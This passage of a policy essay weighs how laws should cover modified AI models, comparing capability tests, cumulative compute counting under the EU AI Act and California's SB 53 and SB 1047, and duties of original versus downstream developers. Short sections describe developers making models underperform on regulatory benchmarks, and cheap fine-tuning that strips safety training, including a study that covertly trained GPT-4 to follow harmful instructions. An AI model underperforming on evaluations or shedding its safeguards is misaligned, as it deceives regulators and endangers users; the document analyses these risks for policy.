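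The proposal specifies how to run each test. On the four question-and-answer benchmarks, the model reasons step by step without worked examples, and the tester averages three runs on three of them. On longer software tasks, the model gets a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. These instructions reduce accidental differences between results, but tests run this way don't measure the most that a determined user could get out of the model. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this limit because they want to compare models.

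Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal usually makes up for about a hundredfold reduction in training compute. A model that fails a standard test might therefore pass if the tester allowed it more attempts or more time to reason. A law would have to specify how much of each the test allows, and a user with more money could give the model more.

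Someone can also improve the model after the test. Pistillo and Villalobos describe three families of models that were fine-tuned with less than 10 per cent of their original training compute. They conclude that fine-tuning can improve narrow skills significantly but usually changes general ability much less. This is a problem for a law on catastrophic risk, because the skill that makes a model dangerous may be narrow. Model A's score on general benchmarks would be reasonable evidence of a lightly fine-tuned version's general ability, but weaker evidence of what that version could do in virology.

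### Late results and old benchmarks

A capability test needs a finished model, so it can govern release but is less useful for duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Forecasts could fill some of the gap, and the Commission accepts them in rebuttals. But Hobbhahn and colleagues describe predicting capabilities from *scaling laws*, the observed relationships between training inputs and performance, as "still elusive". The May 2024 version of SB 1047 would also have depended on such predictions, because its test was based on the performance one could reasonably expect.

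Benchmarks also stop separating the best models as scores approach the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score. The best model in their trial got 97 per cent on HumanEval. They thought HumanEval had plausibly stopped separating frontier models by May 2025, and they expected the same of MMLU-Pro before long. In February 2025 they judged GPQA-diamond clearly unsaturated, but several generations of models have come out since then.

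They recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months. A regulator could do that if the law let it change these details, but a legislature probably couldn't. How much saturation matters depends on the standard. Under California's 2024 standard, a near-perfect score on an old benchmark could still show that a model had reached the required level. Such a score is of little use under the EU's definition, because the regulator has to distinguish the most advanced models from those just behind them.

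### Who runs the tests

A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to have its model score badly on the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider that it could train the model to perform worse on the chosen benchmarks, or run the tests in a way that doesn't bring out the model's full ability. They would forbid training on the test questions and let the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator got much better performance with the same method. They also suggest using hidden test questions.

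They also expect reputation to help, since low scores will put customers off. That is plausible for a company selling access to its best model, but much less so for an anonymous person who uploads a modified open-weight model and has nothing to sell. Even a commercial developer could advertise results from a more generous test setup and give the regulator the lower ones.

Honest developers still have a lot of discretion in testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these were choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to run its own evaluations, and in its *Call for participants* the European Commission seeks expert advice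 on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

Testing one model is manageable, but testing large numbers of them is difficult. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. Their staged procedure also skips the most expensive tests for weak models. If Model A had 1,000 derivatives, running the first benchmark on all of them at those limits would cost $1 million and take 3,000 working days, about a year's work for 14 people. Reusing the same software would make this much cheaper, but someone would still have to obtain the models and investigate failures like R1's.

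The AI Office already has more work than its staff can handle. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and testing derivatives would be only part of their work.

### Models with no recorded ancestry

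The best argument for a capability test over a lineage test is that the tester doesn't need to know where a model came from. The maker of the merge in the seven examples may not know who produced either of its parent models. Without that information, nobody can apply a lineage test to the merge, but anyone with the weights and enough hardware can test its capabilities. The law would cover the merge if it kept Model A's abilities but not if merging had ruined them, which is the right result if the aim is to regulate dangerous models.

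Before anyone can test what a model can do, someone has to know that it exists and is worth testing. A law can make whoever builds the model responsible for this, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office expects providers to have checked the systemic-risk criteria themselves. This works for companies with lawyers, but a hobbyist who merges two downloaded models may never have heard of the AI Act, and someone who wants a dangerous model has no reason to report it.

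A regulator can also wait for others to report models. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on general-purpose models, and the scientific panel can alert it to models that may warrant designation. These reports are more likely to identify a popular derivative than an obscure one. Once the regulator has a model's weights, though, a capability test can show whether the model is covered even if nobody finds out what it was made from.

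## Does counting a model's training compute require knowing its ancestors?

Applying a compute threshold requires knowing how the developer trained the model, whereas a capability test works even on a model of unknown origin. If the developer started from an earlier model, applying the threshold may also require knowing how that model was made. This depends on whether the law counts *cumulative training compute*, meaning all compute counted towards a model's capabilities, including earlier stages and, under some rules, the training of its base model.

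Under a law that counts this way, the total for a model *m* is:

*C*(*m*) = compute spent on *m* itself + *C*(each parent model that counts)

Each parent's total includes the totals of its own parents, so the calculation has to include every ancestor. Totals can only grow from one generation to the next. If everything made from Model A's weights inherits its 2×10^26 FLOP, then every descendant is above the American threshold of 10^26, including the quantised copy and the small fine-tune. For descendants of a model above the threshold, cumulative counting therefore gives the same result as a lineage-based criterion. Cumulative counting can also cover a model whose ancestors were all below the threshold, which inheritance alone can't do.

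### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It then gives examples:

| Compute spent on | Does it count? |
|---|---|
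| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Training weights that the developer merges, averages or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during training | No |
| Evaluations, and experiments whose results the developer discards | No |

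The rule on merged and reused weights makes the EU's compute threshold depend on ancestry. A company that starts from downloaded weights must count the compute used to train them, even though another company did that training. The total for the further-trained version of Model A is therefore 2.8×10^26 FLOP, of which the further training accounts for 8×10^25. The Commission decides separately whether the company that modified the model has any duties, mainly by comparing the compute used for the modification with a third of the original model's compute.

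The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (April 2025) proposed top-tier duties for a company that modified a model below the top tier if the base model's compute and the company's own together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The duties would have applied only if the company knew the base model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The Commission left this test out of the final guidelines.

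Synthetic data, which is training data that a model generates, also has an ancestry. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the developer to count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose Model A has 400 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so each token takes about 8×10^11 FLOP. If the student's developer had A generate 1 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, the developer would add 8×10^23 FLOP to the 6×10^24 used to train the student. It could generate up to 5 trillion tokens before the student passed the EU's threshold. The 2×10^26 FLOP used to train A wouldn't count, though people dispute whether that is good policy.

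A developer that buys synthetic data may not know how much the seller threw away. If the seller kept one sample in ten, the compute used to generate the data is ten times what the buyer would calculate from the samples it received. The Commission acknowledged this problem in the April draft and proposed letting providers use reasonable estimates if they documented their method.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. Text that a chatbot wrote and somebody posted online usually carries no label, so a developer that collects web pages can't work out how much compute was used to generate it. The exclusion is sensible, but it means that a private synthetic dataset stops counting toward the total once it is made public. The annex makes no exception for a developer that publishes its own data, so a developer near the threshold could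 lower its total by releasing a dataset, though this would also give the data to its competitors.

Lawyers have drawn different conclusions about smaller versions of large models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute towards both quantised and distilled variants. That fits the annex for quantised copies, which reuse the original's weights, but conflicts with the annex's exclusion for teacher models. The conflict may be smaller when one company makes both versions. The Commission treats anything a provider does to its own model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A provider's own distilled version might therefore count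 as the same model, while a model that a competitor distilled from it would need its own compute total.

### One merge with two totals

The annex is less clear about models that share an ancestor. Suppose a base model took 8×10^24 FLOP to train. Two developers each fine-tune it with another 5×10^23 FLOP, and a third person averages the two sets of weights, which takes almost no computation. There are two ways to calculate the total:

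- Counting the base once: 8×10^24 + 2 × (5×10^23) = 9×10^24 FLOP
- Counting the base with each fine-tune: 2 × (8×10^24 + 5×10^23) = 1.7×10^25 FLOP

The merged model is below the EU's threshold by the first method and well above it by the second. The Commission tells providers to include the compute "used to train the combined model weights", which could mean either method. The April draft referred instead to the compute used to train "the original models", which more readily suggests adding up the parents' totals.

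Counting the base once is the better reading. The AI Act's measure is the amount of computation used in training, and the base's developer performed those 8×10^24 operations only once. The resulting total also better reflects what the model can probably do, since averaging two lightly modified copies of a model is not equivalent to training one with twice the compute.

However, this method requires more knowledge of the model's ancestry. Someone who downloads the two fine-tunes may find a figure of 8.5×10^24 FLOP in the documentation of each. Adding them gives 1.7×10^25 FLOP, but the figures don't show that this sum counts most of the computation twice. To get the right total, the person has to know that both models came from the same base.

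The discrepancy grows with the number of parents. If the base counts once, a merge of four such fine-tunes totals exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption does not apply because the total must exceed that threshold. Counting the base four times gives 3.4×10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's margin of error is too small to solve the problem. Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. If the estimate is 1.7×10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be as low as 1.2×10^25, which is still above both the threshold and 9×10^24.

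If one company trained the base, made both fine-tunes and merged them, the Commission's broad idea of a lifecycle would support treating everything as one model and counting the base once. The uncertainty about how often to count the base matters most when unrelated developers carry out the three steps. It makes no difference to the merge of Model A's fine-tunes, because A's compute is above the threshold even if counted only once.

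### California's single sentence

SB 53 has no such annex and sets out what to count in a single sentence. In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, the total includes the original training run and any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The statute separately defines the *frontier developer*, who owes the duties, as a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold.

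Neither definition mentions a third party that modifies another company's model. For the firm that trained Model A further with 8×10^25 FLOP, there are at least three possible readings:

- The original run counts no matter who carried it out. The total is 2.8×10^26 FLOP, so the model is a frontier model and the firm is a frontier developer.
- Only the developer's own work counts, because "the developer" is assumed to have carried out the original run as well. The total is 8×10^25 FLOP and the model is not a frontier model.
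- The original run counts for the model but not for the firm. The model is a frontier model at 2.8×10^26 FLOP, but the firm is not a frontier developer because it used only 8×10^25 FLOP itself.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, writes that the statute seems to include a base model's compute when another developer fine-tunes that model. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) also describes the definition as broad, covering compute from initial training and any fine-tuning or modifications. JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute.

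Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, reaches the opposite conclusion about duties. It argues that a person has duties only if that person "(not someone else)" used the 10^26 operations, so companies that fine-tune another developer's model have none. A reader replied by quoting the clause on preceding models and asking why the original training run wouldn't count.

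The reader and the newsletter may both be right, because the reader relies on the definition of a model and the newsletter relies on the definition of a developer. The third reading gives effect to both definitions and fits the wording best, since it is hard to see how a firm "has used" computing power that another company used before the firm was involved. But the definition of a developer refers to the definition of a model, and a court could decide that the original training run therefore counts too.

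The broad reading would also have odd results. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue owe the full set of duties, but smaller frontier developers owe some. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A hobbyist who fine-tuned Model A with 10^22 FLOP could become a frontier developer, although the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Curl suggests that Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively, might also count as one if it fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service.

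The broad reading can also be impossible to apply. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose the compute used to train Qwen, so a company that builds on it and a regulator may both be unable to tell whether the total exceeds 10^26.

But if the base model's compute doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open-weight models and offer products close to the frontier with little oversight. Curl therefore suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. It would also replace a question about ancestry with one about what counts as a substantial AI business.

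Curl expects California's Department of Technology to make this change, but the department can only recommend it to the legislature. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that coverage. A rule based on a developer's own compute makes coverage easier to predict, because a developer can plan its own training run but can't make Alibaba publish a compute figure. Outsiders would have trouble verifying the total whether or not it included the compute used to train a model's ancestors. New York adopted California's wording, so its law has the same ambiguity.

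### Leaving out what anyone can download

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a project paid for or did itself, including abandoned training branches and the training of its own teacher models, except work done only to reduce risks to society. Leaving out that work gives developers no reason to skimp on it. The paper would also exempt models and datasets that a developer gets from others for free.

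They give two reasons for exempting free resources. First, records of where open models and data came from are so inconsistent that it is often impractical to find out how much compute went into them. Second, anyone can already use these resources, so they set a minimum level of capability that everybody can reach without effort.

A developer could exploit the exemption by publishing a half-finished model, downloading it again and starting the count from zero. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may want to count anything the same developer released recently, for instance within six months before work on the new model began. They define a developer to include formal partnerships, so that two companies can't split the work between them.

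In the merge example, someone who downloaded the two fine-tunes from strangers would count almost no compute. A company that made both fine-tunes itself from another developer's open base would count 10^24 FLOP. If the company had also made the base and released it five months earlier, the total would be 9×10^24 FLOP. If it had released the base seven months earlier, the total would be back to 10^24. Casper and colleagues give no evidence for choosing six months over another period, and a developer could wait out the period to avoid counting the base's compute.

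This approach requires less information about ancestry than the EU's, because a developer only has to know who released a resource and when, not how much compute went into it. But it measures how much compute a developer added, not how capable the resulting model is. The further-trained version of Model A would count as 8×10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold, even though A alone is at twice that threshold. Casper and colleagues recognise that regulators may want a special rule for base models already above a threshold, and point to the one in SB 1047, but they don't propose their own.

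Their main example of misleading accounting is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the training of R1, the stronger model whose outputs it used to improve V3. Casper and colleagues are right that this figure understates the cost of the whole project. But DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, so adding R1's full cumulative total to V3's would count V3's pre-training twice, the same problem as in the merge.

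They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute. This could help when part of a model's ancestry is secret. A developer that pays for access to a closed model can't see how much compute its queries use, but it knows how much it paid for them.

### The evidence for a 15 per cent rule

Pistillo and Villalobos worry instead that it is impractical for regulators to track all fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1 per cent of the compute spent on pre-training. They suggest that the United States count fine-tuning towards the threshold only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute, either at once or over several rounds. In the merge example, each fine-tune added about 6 per cent, so neither would count.

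The 15 per cent comes from data in a well-known 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla. Researchers measure how badly a language model predicts text with a number called the *loss*, which falls as training compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the loss varies by about 1 per cent from chance alone, so they look for a fall of 2 per cent to be confident that a model has really improved. They assume that loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.15), where *C* is training compute. The compute needed for a 2 per cent fall is then:

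0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the smallest improvement a statistician could detect, not the smallest that matters for safety. If the random variation were half as large, the same method would give a threshold of about 7 per cent, even though the models would be no more dangerous.

The formula also treats all of the loss as reducible with more compute, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss remains however long a developer trains a model. As an illustration, if four-fifths of the loss were irreducible, a 2 per cent fall in the total would require a 10 per cent fall in the rest. By the same formula, that would take roughly twice the compute, rather than 14.4 per cent more.

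A 15 per cent rule would also miss some large improvements. The calculation is about general training, whereas developers choose fine-tuning data and methods to get a particular improvement with little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a counterexample in a footnote, a method called UL2R that can drastically improve performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. The rule is a reasonable way to separate routine adjustments from large retraining projects, but the evidence doesn't show that fine-tuning below 15 per cent is harmless.

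The rule doesn't remove the need to know a model's ancestry either, because nobody can calculate 15 per cent of the original model's training compute without knowing that total.

### The evidence for a tenfold saving

For models that learn from earlier ones, Pistillo and Villalobos offer two options. A law could cover the new model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, which is a lineage-based criterion. Or it could lower the threshold to offset the compute that reuse saves. They estimate that reuse cuts compute by up to tenfold, which would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

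Much of the evidence for the tenfold figure doesn't measure the compute needed to match a language model's performance. TinyBERT, a distilled language model, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A model a tenth as large uses as much compute if it trains on ten times as many tokens. Other figures come from reinforcement learning, where one agent with teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In another study, the savings were 10 to 15 times for matching an earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

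The paper's most direct comparison is a chart of distilled and ordinary language models, in which the best distilled models reached the same performance with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5. Thresholds adjusted by that factor would be 4×10^25 FLOP in the United States and 4×10^24 in the EU. One distilled model, MiniMA, took 50 times less compute than its teacher, but this shows a saving only if the two models are equally capable.

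The choice between 2.5 and 10 would not affect Model A's student. The student used 6×10^24 FLOP, which is above both adjusted EU thresholds and below both adjusted American ones. In the United States, only the option based on the teacher would cover it.

Pistillo and Villalobos make a similar adjustment for *model expansion*, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. They estimate compute savings of 20 to 76 per cent and suggest an American threshold of 5×10^25 FLOP, or 2×10^25 to be cautious. The 76 per cent figure comes from DeiT-B, an image model. The same technique saved 39 and 60 per cent for two language models.

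Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that they relied on experiments not designed to measure these savings, and they call for more research. Until someone does that research, a legislator could reasonably conclude that reuse saves a lot of compute, but would have little basis for writing a particular multiplier into law.

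## When does a modified model become a new regulated model, and who answers for it?

Legislators don't need a multiplier for reused compute if they write a separate rule for derivatives. Such a rule sets how much additional training makes a modified model a new one, and it can also assign responsibility for smaller changes. California's SB 1047 contained such a rule when the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act contain another.

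### SB 1047's two categories

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) treated anyone whose fine-tuning met both thresholds for a new covered model, 3×10^25 FLOP in compute and $10 million in cost, as that model's developer. They had the same duties as a company that had trained a covered model from scratch, including a written safety protocol, a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut the model down.

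Below that level, the bill had a second category called the "covered model derivative". It included unmodified copies, copies altered in ways other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some copies with less fine-tuning. Before releasing its model, the original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and these derivatives from causing a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It could not release the model if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable.

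Some duties, including those on cybersecurity, shutdown and incident reports, applied only to derivatives the developer controlled. Model A's developer would therefore not have needed a way to switch off a quantised copy on someone else's computer, but before publishing the weights it would have had to consider what others might do with them.

The definition of a derivative also had a gap, apparently a drafting accident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis of the bill, describes an earlier version in which every fine-tune of up to 3×10^25 FLOP was a derivative. Legislators later added the $10 million test to both categories, so the final text, read literally, made a fine-tune below that limit a derivative only if it cost more than $10 million. The bill's main thresholds imply a price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, so $10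 million would buy 10^25 FLOP. At that price, only fine-tunes between 10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP would have been derivatives, and the small fine-tune of Model A, at 10^22 FLOP, would have been in neither category.

The cost test was presumably meant to reassure small firms. The *Guide to SB 1047* said that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the bill didn't apply to readers who would spend less than $10 million on fine-tuning. But the bill's literal wording may also have freed the original developer from duties for cheap fine-tunes, including those that remove safeguards. A court might have avoided that result, because the developer had to assess the risks of "post-training modifications" in its safety protocol, and the bill defined these to include any fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

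### The same work by different companies

In the EU, whether a modified model counts as a new model depends first on who modified it. The European Commission treats a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle, including changes after release and work the provider commissions from others. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, but it never has to treat a later version as a new model.

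Under the stricter April 2025 draft, the European Commission would have presumed that a provider had made a distinct top-tier model if the provider's own later work used more than about 3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. The final one-third test applies only to downstream actors, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.

If Model A's own developer trained it further with 8×10^25 FLOP, the result would therefore still be Model A. If another firm did the same training, it would have used 40 per cent of the original compute and would become the provider of a new model. There is some justification for this difference, since the original developer already has duties for everything it does to the model, whereas a second firm would have none unless the law imposed them.

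It isn't always clear who counts as the modifier. Customers can fine-tune some closed models through an online service without receiving the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the modifier would often be the original provider for a closed model and the downloader for an open one.

### The one-third test

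In its guidelines, the European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original training compute is an "indicative criterion" of such a change. The Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only the compute test. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

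The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the original training and the modification both follow the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, the number of parameters cancels out:

modification compute ÷ original compute = new training tokens ÷ original training tokens

The test is then whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 5.2 trillion tokens. The threshold can be oddly high for small models with large datasets. The guidelines' annex includes a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

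The Commission cites no experiments to support the one-third threshold, only its expectation that a modification of that size will change a model significantly. In July 2025 it thought that few modifications might meet the criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Within a year there was a prominent example. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to a Cursor executive, only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base, or about nine times the EU threshold. For the next version, Composer 2.5, the newsletter post *Model Drop* puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85 per cent.

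A modifier that becomes a provider needs to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If Cursor offers Composer 2.5 in the EU, it would have to summarize its additional training data, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists as undisclosed.

The modifier's duties are much heavier if the base model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. The modifier can apparently try to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that narrow retraining has ruined the model's general abilities.

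### When the original figure is secret

A modifier may be unable to apply the one-third test because the developer hasn't disclosed the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, because 10^23 is the level at which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose.

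| Compute used for the base model | EU threshold if the figure is known | EU threshold if it can't be known or estimated | SB 1047 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×10^24 | 2.7×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 | None, because the base is not covered |
| 2×10^26 (Model A) | 6.7×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 | 3×10^25, if over $10 million |
| 5×10^26 | 1.7×10^26 | 3.3×10^24 | 3×10^25, if over $10 million |

For the largest base model in the table, the EU threshold is 50 times lower when the model's original training compute is secret. Suppose two firms each modify that model with 10^25 FLOP, 2 per cent of the original compute. A firm that knows the original figure is not a provider under the indicative criterion, but one that can neither learn nor estimate it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

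The fallback assumes that the base model used exactly 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the presumption of systemic risk begins, so it errs on the side of regulating the modifier. It also gives modifiers a reason to prefer base models with published compute figures. But the original developer controls that information and has a reason to withhold it if it wants its customers to take on responsibility.

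A rough estimate would often solve the problem. Epoch AI's benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the true figure for the largest base model were lower than estimated by that factor, a third of it would still be about 7.6×10^25 FLOP, far more than either firm used. However, the Commission doesn't explain whether a modifier may rely on an estimate outside the Commission's 30 per cent margin or must use the fallback.

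### A model with systemic risk and no clear provider

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8×10^24 FLOP, below the EU's top tier, and another firm trains it further with 2.1×10^24. The firm has to count the compute behind the weights it reused, so the total is 1.01×10^25 FLOP and the AI Act presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities. But the firm used only 26 per cent of the base model's compute, which is below the one-third criterion for becoming a provider.

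The original developer doesn't seem to be the modified model's provider either. It didn't make that model or put it on the market, and the Commission's lifecycle includes only work that a provider does or commissions. If the one-third figure is decisive, nobody has to notify the Commission or assess the risks.

The April draft's combined-compute test would have made the modifier responsible. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, supported that test because it would have stopped companies from avoiding top-tier duties by splitting development among themselves.

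The modifier is still the most plausible provider. The one-third figure is only an indicator, and moving a model into the tier presumed to have systemic risk can be seen as a significant change in that risk. The presumption is also in the act itself, which takes precedence over the guidelines. However, the Commission proposed an explicit rule for this situation and then dropped it, and 26 per cent more training may change little. A firm that had relied on the published criterion could reasonably object to a fine.

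If the original developer had kept its compute figure secret and nobody could estimate it, the fallback threshold would be 3.3×10^22 FLOP and the modifier would clearly be a provider. But the modifier wouldn't know whether the total compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so it wouldn't know whether it had top-tier duties.

The gap is narrow for a single modification. If the base model used *B* FLOP, a modifier can add at most *B*/3 without exceeding the threshold, for a total of 4*B*/3. That is more than 10^25 only if *B* is more than 7.5×10^24. A chain of modifiers could start from a much smaller base. If four firms in turn each added 30 per cent to the compute used for the model they received, a base of 4×10^24 FLOP would grow to 1.14×10^25, and no firm would have added more than a third to the model it received. Measured against the first model in the chain, though, the second firm's contribution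 would already be 39 per cent. The Commission doesn't specify which comparison to use.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes a similar uncertainty when one firm makes several small modifications over time and advises firms to keep a running total.

### Responsibility for smaller modifications

Orrick finds that neither the AI Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a model modified with less than a third of the original compute. It infers that the original provider is responsible, even if somebody else made the changes, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark.

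That inference probably goes too far if it means that the original provider has to document every third party's fine-tune, since the Commission doesn't count that work as part of the original model's lifecycle. But the Commission justifies the one-third test by saying that providers can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that they should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The most sensible reading is that a top-tier provider must consider ordinary fine-tuning in its own risk assessment, though possibly nobody has to document the individual changes.

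The AI Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes. Orrick therefore recommends contracts that require customers to report modifications, allow audits and reimburse the provider for fines they cause. California's SB 1047 would have limited this approach by voiding contract terms that shifted liability to customers in return for access to a model.

Contracts are also harder to use with open-weight models. A provider that restricts modification can lose the AI Act's exemptions for free and open-source models, although the Commission accepts proportionate limits on dangerous uses. Providers of models with systemic risk have less to lose from such restrictions because those exemptions don't apply to them.

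Hacker and Holweg would also make a company a provider if it put its own name on someone else's model, even if it didn't change the weights. Under their proposal, a hypothetical Prompt Company would be responsible for "PromptCompany-GPT" but could avoid this by calling the product "UnicornGPT". This rule is easy to apply, but a product's name doesn't affect how dangerous the model is or who can make it safer.

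### How little compute can change a model's behaviour

Compute is a poor guide to whether a modification makes a model more dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research showing that people can undo a model's safety training at relatively low cost while largely preserving its capabilities. In one study, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. Modifications can also have unintended effects beyond weakening safeguards. Hacker and Holweg point to *emergent misalignment*, in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly.

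Modifiers can also improve capabilities with little compute. Davidson and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, measured improvements by how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques they studied improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. A model that does better on benchmarks may not have improved equally at everything. But the fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, so such modifications would fall far below both a 33 per cent threshold and SB 1047's threshold, which was 15 per cent of the compute used for Model A.

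There is much less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The experiments show that cheap modifications can make a model more dangerous, but not how often this happens in practice.

### The case for upstream duties

Hacker and Holweg base their argument for regulating the original developer on the *least-cost avoider* principle, which assigns a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The developer can add a safeguard once, at the source, so that a thousand downstream companies don't each have to add their own.

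Williams and colleagues add that many developers already take some of the necessary steps, such as monitoring customers, restricting fine-tuning and leaving a safety margin in capability tests to allow for later improvements. Regulating only upstream developers also keeps the number of regulated companies manageable. Williams and colleagues report that the model repository Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

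However, many of these upstream measures are impractical for open-weight models. Even with closed models, developers can't predict every dangerous modification, and a developer held strictly liable for its customers' changes might ban modification or store customers' conversations for long periods. Williams and colleagues also worry that a company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

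A rule that places duties only on the original provider can also leave no one responsible for a foreseeable harm. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a top-tier model on hate speech. Under such a rule, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, because the original provider didn't make it and the organisation would be exempt.

### The case for downstream duties

A regulator with power over modifiers could act directly against the organisation that modified a model. Modifiers also know what data they added and what they want the model to do, which the original developer often doesn't. With even a light duty to register, regulators would know who is modifying powerful models.

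The main objection is cost, because start-ups would have to pay for compliance and regulators would have to supervise many more companies. Some modifiers also can't assess the risks well, particularly if they have no access to the weights and don't know how the original developer trained the model. Someone who deliberately makes a dangerous model is unlikely to register it, though a legal duty would let authorities act once they discover the model instead of waiting for it to cause harm.

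Legislators could instead leave smaller modifications to tort law, which lets people sue over harm they suffer. Courts can deal with risks that nobody anticipated, and careful modifiers would face lower compliance costs. But Williams and colleagues point out that tort law works only after the harm has happened, and that victims may struggle to prove which developer was careless. Hacker and Holweg want liability to reinforce regulation. They argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and that the same test should decide whether the firm is a new provider.

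### Dividing the duties

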